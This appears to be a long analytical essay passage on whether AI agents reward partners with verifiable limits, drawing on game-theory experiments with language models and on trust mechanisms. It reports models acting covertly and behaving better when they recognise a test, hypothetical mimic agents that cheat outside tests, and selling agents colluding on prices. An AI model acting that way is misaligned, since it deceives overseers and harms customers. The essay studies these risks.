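| Chen | Fifteen from OpenAI and three from Anthropic | Dividing ten points | Ten or more rounds of earlier divisions | Agents divided points between two candidates, and in some tests could leave their group |

The first three therefore test reputation under forced matching. An agent could treat a partner worse for having a bad record, but it could not choose a different one. Chen's agents could favour one candidate over another, which is closer to partner choice, but the favoured candidate did not then become their partner.

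### Records worked less well than contracts

Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximise its own points in the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player group project and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less, so each has an incentive to undercut the other.

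The models played these games in their original form and in five variants. In the first, the same players met repeatedly. In the second and third, players met new partners every round and saw each partner's record, and in the third they also saw the records of that partner's past partners. In the fourth, players could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew. In the fifth, they could sign a contract that moved points between them depending on what they did. The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

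A contract can work like the compensation in Han's agreements. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, if both players agree that anyone who defects must give the other 2 points, each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. A mediator can also bring about cooperation by cooperating for both players if both delegate and defecting for anyone who delegates alone, much like CliqueBot, which cooperates only with its own copy.

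The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which users switch to the models that earn most.

| What the games included | Six models in equal numbers | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| The same partner repeatedly | 0.59 | 0.99 |
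| New partners and their records | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| New partners, their records and those of earlier partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| A mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| A contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these additions can support full cooperation under the same strict standard of rationality, except the simpler kind of record, which can do so only under a weaker standard. The experiment used the payoffs above and an 80 per cent chance of another round. With a partner who never forgives a defection, a player who always cooperates can then expect 10 points, while a player who defects at once can expect 7, from 3 in the first round and 1 in each of about four later rounds. The models therefore had enough to gain from cooperating, but with changing partners they mostly failed to do so.

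Models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. The most discouraging result was that they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. An agent has little reason to build a good record if it makes others less likely to cooperate.

That comparison has a weakness, because players lack a history only in the first round, and models may have become less cooperative as the game went on, whatever their partner's record showed. The models might also have reacted differently if they could have picked the partner with the best record. An agent with a clean record would then have gained extra games, whereas here it met the same number of partners as one that cheated.

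Contracts and mediators are much closer to a visible limit. An agent that delegates to a public mediator gives up the option to defect, and everyone knows what the mediator will do. These were the two most successful additions, but they worked by changing how assigned players treated each other. No agent could look for a partner who had signed a contract and avoid one who had not. The results support the view that enforcement matters, but do not show whether limits help an agent to be chosen.

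Without any of these additions, tending to cooperate was a disadvantage. GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, while the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o scored −0.13, less than it would have scored if everyone had defected, and it disappeared when users switched to better-performing models.

### Why gossip did better

Zhu and colleagues had much more success with reputation. In their donation game, each donor became a recipient in its next game. In the gossip condition, the recipient told everyone what the donor had done, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

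If others refuse to help anyone with a reputation for refusing, cooperation can last as long as a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth at least as much now as the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. Lie-Panis and colleagues found the same condition for returning a stranger's trust. In the experiment, a next-round payoff of 1 was worth 0.99 now, and the agents were told that the game would continue indefinitely.

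| Model | Donations without gossip | Donations with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2, reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip also helped agents protect themselves. When an agent that never donated joined the population, others helped it less as complaints accumulated. In another test, two agents never donated, praised each other and spread false complaints about everyone else. With most of the models, the population still earned more than these two, because agents compared the gossip with their own experience.

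Several differences could explain why reputation worked so much better here than for Tewolde and colleagues. Each of Zhu's populations used a single model, so its agents were likely to interpret messages in the same way, whereas Tewolde's players had to cooperate with models that reasoned differently. Only one player acts at a time in the donation game, and future payoffs counted for more for Zhu's agents.

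The messages themselves also seem to have mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless agents had been told which number was good. Even when told, several models did worse than with full messages. Unlike a list of past actions, a full message can show whether the recipient thought a refusal was justified, information that indirect reciprocity often lacks.

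So gossip probably makes reputation easier for language models to use, but these results don't show that models would seek out a reputable partner.

### Reasoning models and free-riding

Two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, reported that models become less cooperative when they reason at length before answering. Tewolde and colleagues cite both studies for the finding that these reasoning models tend to free-ride, or benefit from what others contribute without contributing themselves. If so, more capable models might take advantage of a partner's limit.

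Later results cast doubt on reasoning as the cause of defection. In Tewolde's unmodified games, recent models defected whether or not they reasoned first. Zhu's reasoning models never donated without gossip, but with it they donated about 85 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as the chat models. They also mostly refused when they knew the game would end after a fixed number of rounds, where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, while some chat models kept donating. Reasoning models seem to follow incentives more closely than chat models, whether those incentives favour cooperation or defection.

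Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern in much smaller models. Each model faced a stranger in a single prisoner's dilemma and was shown the stranger's public score, which ranged from −5 to 5. Reasoning models cooperated with high scorers 53 percentage points more often than with low scorers, compared with 37 points for ordinary chat models. Reasoning models also cooperated 12 points more often when told that future opponents would see their choice, while chat models did so 4 points more often.

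In longer games, reasoning models often defected because they calculated the payoff from only one round. Jung and colleagues reminded one of them, Qwen3-8B, that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. After the reminder, it cooperated 80 percentage points more often with a generous opponent than with an exploitative one, up from 53. The same reminder did not improve a chat model's behaviour. A model that fails to reward good partners may therefore be failing to look ahead, which an instruction or different training could correct.

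However, when their choice was private, reasoning models sometimes defected more against a stranger with a perfect score of 5 than against one with a score of 4. The higher score marked a more trustworthy partner, who was also safer to cheat. An honest agent would be better protected if it could refuse to deal with anyone who acted in private.

In the same study, Jung and colleagues gave two agents in each group of five something like a limit by telling them to remain cooperative and resist retaliating. Among reasoning models, the other three cooperated more than in groups without such agents, but among chat models they cooperated less. The agents played anonymously and saw only overall statistics from earlier games, so the others could not recognise the two cooperative agents or choose to play with them again.

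### Individual records against group loyalty

A good record is less useful if others judge an agent by its group. Chen tested this with small societies of language models, usually eight agents split into two groups with arbitrary names. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made separate decisions in which it could also keep points for itself.

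When giving left the giver with less, group names alone made little difference, and agents gave members of their own group only about 2 points more than outsiders. Seeing ten rounds in which groups mostly favoured their own had a larger effect, raising favouritism by a further 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. This favouritism also extended to strangers who carried a group's name but had no record of their own.

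Chen then replaced the ten rounds with invented histories. In one, each group favoured its own members. Another was the same except that one member of the agent's group had always given the agent 0 to 2 points out of 10, and one outsider had always given it 8 to 10. The agent then divided points between these two. A positive figure in the table means the agent gave more to the member of its own group.

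| Model | Both candidates had favoured their own group | The group member was stingy and the outsider generous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | −4.0 |

Eleven of the OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, and the four smallest favoured their own group. Of the four studies, this one includes the newest models and gives the clearest evidence that capable language models reward an individual's good conduct when they can compare candidates. But the agent had already received the generosity, and there were no later rounds in which a good partner could be useful, so the agent may have been repaying a favour more than choosing someone to rely on.

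The wording of the task also affected the results. Showing group names during the decision moved GPT-4o back towards its own group. History had almost no effect on some smaller models when the task was described more plainly, but it affected nine of the stronger models under every wording.

These results suggest that, for an agent with a real limit, a personal record matters most. A newcomer has none, so others may judge it by the group it appears to belong to. If that group has behaved well, a mimic can benefit by joining it or copying its name.

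Chen also tested whether agents would leave a group that mistreated them. In one invented continuation, two members of an agent's own group repeatedly mistreated it while the rest went along with it. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, 92 to 100 per cent of agents gave up 3 of their 10 points to change groups. When nothing had gone wrong, on 13 of the 15 models, no agent gave up points to leave.

They were much less willing to leave for a better offer. In a society with rich and poor groups, agents received 2,304 free offers to change group. Agents on eight models accepted none, and those on six others accepted at most 10 per cent. Those that refused usually explained that members of their own group had treated them well. If agents leave bad partners but not adequate ones, partner choice will discourage cheating but won't produce the competition to be generous that Roberts described. However,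 the offers were to join wealthier groups, which would not necessarily have treated the agents better.

### Why results with people may not carry over

Two comparisons give reason for caution about using experiments with people to fill the gaps, even though language models learn from human writing. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with published human results. In the prisoner's dilemma, people typically cooperate between 20 and 50 per cent of the time, but each model cooperated either far more often or not at all. Only three reproduced the way human cooperation declines when the dilemma is repeated.

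*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested smaller open models with fixed or changing partners. People cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner, while most models cooperated at a high rate in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed. This is the reverse of what Tewolde and colleagues found with larger models, so size, training or instructions may matter as much as the rules of the game. The finding that people become more generous when others can choose between them is weak evidence that language models will do the same.

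### An experiment with a verifiable limit

None of these studies let agents verify that a partner was unable to cheat and choose it for that reason. In games where programs or models read each other's strategies, agents could examine a limit, but the experimenters assigned their partners. An experiment to test whether artificial agents reward a limit would have to vary both whether agents can see the limit and whether they can choose their partners.

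The trust game with 3 euros would be a suitable test. Language models would play as trustors and trustees, with instructions to earn as much as possible. The game software would force half of the trustees to return 4 of the 6 euros and leave the others free to keep everything. In some rounds, trustors could check with the software whether a trustee was bound. In others, they would see only the trustee's claim to be bound, which free trustees could also make. In the remaining rounds, they would get no information.

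Trustors would either receive a trustee at random and decide whether to send the money, or choose among all the trustees. Each trustee could serve any number of trustors. If there are as many trustors as trustees, and trustors care only about money and expect free trustees to keep everything, a bound trustee should earn the following on average:

| What trustors know | Random trustee | Free choice of trustee |
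|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individual trustees | 0 | 0 |
| The trustee's own claim | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the trustee is bound | 2 | 4 |

Without reliable information, a trustor expects to get back 2 euros on average, so she keeps her 3. When she can check whether a trustee is bound, she sends money to any bound trustee she meets, and that trustee earns 2 euros. When trustors can also choose their partners, those who would have met a free trustee go to a bound one instead, which doubles bound trustees' earnings to 4 euros. The increase from 0 to 2 euros would measure the effect of commitment, and the increase from 2 to 4 the effect of being chosen.

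Trustors could also choose between a bound trustee and a free one with a long record of returning money. If the chance of another round is 80 per cent, as in the party example, trustors should value the two almost equally when the free trustee would gain 6 euros from a single betrayal. If they learn that the next betrayal would gain it 12 euros, they should prefer the bound trustee. Trustors who still showed no preference would be relying on the free trustee's record even where it is a poor guide.

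Lowering the amount that bound trustees return would show how much trustors value certainty. If four in five trustees who claim to be bound really are, a claim is worth 3.20 euros on average. A trustor who cares only about average earnings should prefer a verified trustee who returns 3.30 euros, but not one who returns 3.10.

The experimenters would need to rule out other reasons for choosing a bound trustee. Models might favour any partner described as restricted, so some trustees should have a verified restriction unrelated to money. Models might also trust copies of themselves. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* mentions a preprint whose title states that signals of similarity can induce cooperation. Trustors and trustees should therefore run on different models in some rounds. The experimenters should also vary the wording and payoffs, because models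 may recognise the standard game from their training.

Finally, trustees could choose whether to accept the limit. A trustee that understood the mechanism would accept it only when trustors could check it. If trustees accepted it equally often whether or not it could be checked, they might simply prefer to appear honest. If they always refused, they would lose trustors to any rival that accepted.

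## What an AI system can show others about its limits

In the proposed experiment, trustors could ask the game software whether a trustee was bound, but an AI agent that deals with strangers has no source of information that reliable. Suppose Ann's agent can pay a supplier's agent 3 euros in advance for goods worth 4 euros to her, and the supplier's agent could take the money and deliver nothing. As in the trust game, paying makes sense only if the chance of delivery is greater than three quarters. The supplier can offer several kinds of evidence that its agent will deliver.

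### Published rules

Some AI developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) covers a case much like Ann's, in which a Claude model negotiates for one person with an AI agent that represents another. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. Claude may be suspicious of an agent that shows ill intent.

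OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a stricter limit. An agent and its user first agree on a scope, which covers the goals the agent may pursue, the money and data it may use, and when it must ask for approval. The agent and any agents it delegates work to must then stay within this scope, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. This rule is from the October 2025 version. OpenAI last revised the document in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* does not mention the rule.

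A published rule makes a breach easier to recognise and more embarrassing for the developer, but it may protect someone other than Ann. OpenAI's scope rule protects users from their own agents, and here the user is the supplier, who decides what its agent may do. OpenAI forbids deception unless the agent's instructions explicitly authorise it and no higher rule forbids it, but Ann's agent cannot see the supplier's instructions. Anthropic also lets businesses change some of Claude's default behaviour, and it has built some specialised models that do not fully fit the constitution.

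Anthropic usually prefers to rely on a model's judgement rather than strict rules. It accepts that this makes behaviour less predictable, and sees a stronger case for rules where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Advance payment looks like such a case, because the supplier would gain by talking its agent into an exception. Ann's agent could more easily rely on a strict rule.

Neither company claims that its models always follow its rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rules as a target, usually up to three months ahead of current models' behaviour. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model that gives the right answers in training for the wrong reasons may behave differently elsewhere.

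D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that people can be confident in an AI system's morality only to the extent that they are confident of four things together: the rules are correct, training has reliably instilled them, the system can apply them to particular cases, and it can estimate what they require when it cannot apply them directly.

For Ann, the rules are correct if they forbid cheating her. If her agent is 90 per cent sure of each of the four points and treats them as independent, it can be only 66 per cent sure of all of them, which is too little to justify paying. It would need to be about 93 per cent sure of each. The supplier's agent might still deliver for another reason, such as the prospect of more orders.

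### Test results

Tests can show how far a model's conduct differs from its rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) gave OpenAI's models 596 short conversations, each designed to test one clause of the Model Spec. GPT-4o, an older model, complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, also marked the answers. It used a short guide for each conversation, which the researchers had checked against sample answers labelled by people.

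Ann's agent cannot learn from these percentages how likely the supplier's agent is to deliver. In one conversation, the developer's instructions allow only one haiku per reply and the user asks for three, so a model fails if it writes three. Guo and Wolfe did not weight the conversations by importance, and they caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously. They used simple everyday situations in which nobody tried to trick the model, and they did not test agents that carry out tasks on their own.

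A model may also recognise that it is in a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. After training against covert rule-breaking, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 0.4 per cent of test cases, down from 13 per cent. But models sometimes reasoned that they were probably in a test, which made them less likely to act covertly. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear when a model believes nobody is testing it.

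Suppose half of all agents have a real limit and the rest are mimics, which cheat in every test they fail to recognise. The table shows how sure an observer can be that an agent has a real limit if the agent passes every test.

| How often a mimic recognises a test | After 20 clean tests | After 100 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 89% | More than 99% |
| 99% of the time | 55% | 73% |
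| Always | 50% | 50% |

If mimics recognise 99 per cent of tests, Ann's agent is still just short of the confidence it needs after 100 clean tests. OpenAI instructs its models to act as if their actions have real effects, even when they are probably in a test. A model that followed this instruction would be easier to judge, but a test that the model recognises cannot show whether it follows the instruction elsewhere.

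OpenAI added the scope rule to the Model Spec in September 2025. Six months later, when Guo and Wolfe published their results, the company was still testing agents' conduct internally. The published scores therefore do not measure how reliably its models stay within an agreed scope.

A developer that gives up revenue by withholding a model that failed its tests offers better evidence of its standards than one that only publishes them, although it may have withheld the model only because it feared being sued. This is evidence about the developer, so Ann's agent still has to judge whether a model that passed the tests will behave as well in a real deal.

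### A record shared by many copies

A record of past dealings is harder to fake than good behaviour in tests, because an agent that behaves well in a real deal gives up money. Such a record can also grow much faster for AI agents than for people, because copies of a model with the same instructions share its dispositions. When a large temptation came up in one round in 100, a trustor needed about 110 clean rounds to be 75 per cent sure of a trustee. If 1,000 copies of the supplier's agent each complete one deal a day, together they complete 110 deals in less than three hours.

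But copies also tend to fail together. Suppose Ann has orders with 100 suppliers, and each supplier's agent has a 10 per cent chance of cheating in a shortage. If the agents behave independently, about ten will cheat, and the chance of more than 20 doing so is less than one in 1,000. If they are all copies of one agent and react alike, there is a 90 per cent chance that none will cheat and a 10 per cent chance that all 100 will. Ann's average loss is the same in both cases, but in the second she could lose all 100 orders at once. If the agent cheats only in a shortage, she could not learn this from thousands of honest deals in normal times.

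A supplier can change its agent's behaviour with a single new instruction, whereas a person's character rarely changes so quickly. The supplier could have the agent deliver what customers pay for until they trust it, then tell it to keep the next thousand payments without delivering anything.

The developer may also change the underlying model. OpenAI's release notes list updates to GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 and 16 March 2026. Between those dates, the company removed its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT and automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. In January 2026 it had also unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned in one of its settings, and it restored the earlier level on 4 February. These cases show that an agent can change in the middle of a deal without its partner's agreement, even when the change has nothing to do with cheating.

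Observers therefore have to decide what a record applies to. If it applies only to a particular model with particular instructions, even an honest agent loses its good reputation with each update. A record that applies to the owner survives updates, but the owner can use a good one to win trust for an agent that behaves quite differently.

### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

An owner with a bad record can also start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick studied this problem among internet users in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), and they mention a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved to other groups with new stories. An owner of AI agents could do this on a much larger scale by opening a thousand accounts for a thousand copies.

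In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. If only one player defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name. After each round, a fixed share of players leave and the same number arrive.

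If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had broken the rules in the previous round. This arrangement fails when players can change names freely, because a player can defect, change names and defect again, earning 2 in every round while honest players earn 1.

Cooperation can survive under a system of dues, in which newcomers must cooperate with established players who defect against them. Suppose 10 per cent of players leave after each round, and newcomers cooperate when they meet each other. Newcomers then earn −0.8 on average in their first round, and established players earn 1.1 per round.

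A player who breaks the rules gains 1 immediately. But the player has a 90 per cent chance of still being there in the next round, and will then have to start again as a newcomer and earn 1.9 less. The expected loss is 1.71, which is more than the gain. Refusing to pay the dues also gains 1 and leads to the same expected loss, so either choice leaves the player worse off.

Dues reduce the average payoff from 1 to 0.91 per round. If 30 per cent of players left after each round, it would fall to 0.79. If more than about 38 per cent left, a single round of dues would no longer deter cheats, mainly because too many would leave before paying them.

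In theory, established players could treat newcomers well as long as no established player had broken the rules in the previous round. But then a single mistake would turn everyone against newcomers. If each of 10,000 players made one mistake in 10,000 rounds on average, somebody would make a mistake in 63 per cent of rounds. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes or a few malicious players, no equilibrium produces much more cooperation than dues do. Honest newcomers therefore have to put up with distrust.

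If each update makes an AI agent a newcomer, an agent updated every second round would average only 0.15 per round, compared with 1.1 for an established one. Owners would then have a reason to delay updates, including those that make their agents safer.

An entry fee would let others trust newcomers immediately. In the example, the fee would have to exceed 1.11 to deter cheats, who would pay it again for each new name. But a fee that high would keep out an agent that wanted only one deal, worth 1 to it. Friedman and Resnick also object that fees exclude people who have little to gain from joining.

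They also propose an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given field of activity, such as a set of support groups. It would not reveal the person's real name, but a bad record would follow them throughout that field. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the responsible person or company, because if every copy of an agent could have its own, an owner could get a new identifier by starting another copy.

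### Proof of which model is running

Ann's agent can use a permanent identifier to find out who is responsible, but not which model it is dealing with. The supplier could claim to use a well-tested model and run a different one. Remote attestation can help Ann's agent detect this. A chip in the supplier's computer calculates a short code from the model file and signs it with a key that the supplier cannot read. If anyone alters the file, the code changes. Ann's agent can compare the code with the one for the model that independent testers examined.

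If the chip is secure, this shows that the test results and the record belong to the model that is running, but not how the model will behave in a new situation. It also doesn't reveal the model's instructions unless the signed code covers them. This matters because a model that keeps its word under ordinary instructions might break it when its owner tells it to. Unlike a player in a program equilibrium, who can read the other player's choices from its code, Ann's agent cannot read a large model's choices from its billions of parameters.

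The supplier may have good reason to keep its instructions secret, since they might include the lowest price it would accept. It could show them to a neutral inspector, who would certify only that they do not permit cheating. Ann's agent would then have to rely on the inspector to spot a harmful instruction. Even an accurate certificate would not help if the supplier could pass the payment to a second agent that nobody had inspected.

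### Deposits, liability and the law

If Ann's agent cannot predict how the other agent will behave, it can ask for a deposit as security against cheating. A deposit of 13 euros deters an agent that could gain 12 euros by cheating once. But if 100 copies of that agent rely on the same deposit and all cheat on the same day, together they gain 1,200 euros and lose only 13. Each open deal therefore needs its own deposit. For 100 deals, the supplier has to set aside 1,300 euros, which is harder for a small firm than for a large one.

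Under legal liability, the owner pays only if a court finds a breach, so the owner does not have to set money aside in advance. Liability makes the agent's character less important if Ann can identify the owner and the court can make the owner pay.

Supporters of "law-following AI" argue that powerful agents could make courts less effective. They imagine two AI companies considering a deal to share future profits, so that neither has to neglect safety in a race with the other. Each company may fear that the other's agents will secretly earn money and send it directly to shareholders, out of a court's reach. The agents might also corrupt the court. The companies may then fail to make the deal, though it would benefit both.

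Under the proposed solution, both companies would use only advanced agents that obey the law and treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector, bound to confidentiality, would check the agents. If a term was unclear, both sides would choose the reading that restricted the agents more. In a dispute, neither company could use AI that was unavailable to the other.

A general duty to obey the law can cover forms of cheating that the parties did not foresee. But the inspector would find it as hard as Ann's agent does to predict what an AI system will do. Even supporters do not expect the agreement to be free of loopholes. The duty would also allow any cheating that is legal. When agents deal across borders, the parties would have to agree which country's law applies.

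### Whether AI systems can believe people

AI systems may also need evidence that people will keep their promises. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* considers a model that has developed goals its developer did not choose. The developer might want to offer it something in return for its help. Both could gain from a deal, but the model would have good reasons to doubt the offer. Developers routinely lie to models in tests and have a great deal of control over what models learn. No law protects a model from fraud, and it may be unable to tell its developer from a customer pretending to be the developer.

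Forethought suggests that developers reserve a pair of markers for statements they guarantee are not intentionally deceptive. A developer would remove these markers from anything its customers typed and keep a log of every authorised use. A compliance officer would review the log and publish a report every quarter.

The developer would also teach its models about the policy. It would promise not to make false offers of cooperation to models that did not know about the policy, except in some safety tests. If deception harmed a model, the developer would aim to compensate it, and it would keep the files of all the models it had deployed so that it could do this later.

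The markers are useful only if they rarely appear on invented offers. Suppose a model receives 99 invented offers in tests for every real one. The model has little reason to believe that an offer without markers is real. If every real offer carries the markers and one invented offer in 1,000 does too, a marked offer is real 91 per cent of the time. If one invented offer in 100 carries them, the figure falls to about 50 per cent.

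The policy is a limit that a developer places on itself, so a model would have to judge whether it is real. The developer could, for example, fake the public discussion that teaches the model about the policy. Forethought thinks that advanced models may be able to recognise a fake, or may think a company is unlikely to go to the trouble of making one.

The draft also has an exception for models that must withstand any possible input. After training these models not to rely on the markers, the developer may test them with false statements between the markers. Forethought presents the draft as a rough research note. It leaves open how firmly a company should commit to each part and how the company could change the policy later, both of which a model would need to know to rely on the promise for long.

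### When agents cooperate against outsiders

An agent can keep every promise to its partners and still harm other people. D'Alessandro points out that following moral rules does not guarantee that an AI system is safe, and that a safe system need not be moral.

Agents that sell things, for example, could cooperate against their customers. Suppose two shops use AI agents to sell the same lamp, which costs each shop 6 euros. Sixty customers would pay up to 10 euros for it, and another 40 would pay up to 8. If the shops compete, the price falls to about 6 euros. All 100 customers buy a lamp, and together they pay about 320 euros less than the most they would have paid.

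If both agents charge 10 euros, only 60 customers buy. The shops earn 120 euros each, and the customers gain nothing. But either agent could charge 9.90, sell to all 60 and earn 234 euros. The shops therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. If each shop can prove that its agent will not undercut as long as the other agent doesn't, they can keep the price at 10 euros. Together the shops gain 240 euros by cooperating, but the customers lose 320.

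Much of the evidence that helps Ann's agent would also help the shops. If only business partners contributed to an agent's record, an agent that kept to the agreed price would have an excellent record. The shops could even use deposits to penalise undercutting.

A duty to obey the law protects customers better, because many countries prohibit price-fixing. The Model Spec's highest-ranking rules are partly meant to stop models from breaking the law, and OpenAI also wants agents to limit disruption to people other than their users. But two agents might arrive at the same high price without an agreement that a court could identify. This may be more likely if they are copies of one model and reason in the same way.

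Customers are also better off if they can buy elsewhere. A third shop could charge 7 euros, sell to all 100 customers and earn 100 euros. But if customers' agents distrust newcomers, the third shop may have to sell at a loss until it has built a track record. These early losses, which deter cheats, would then also help the first two shops keep their price at 10 euros.
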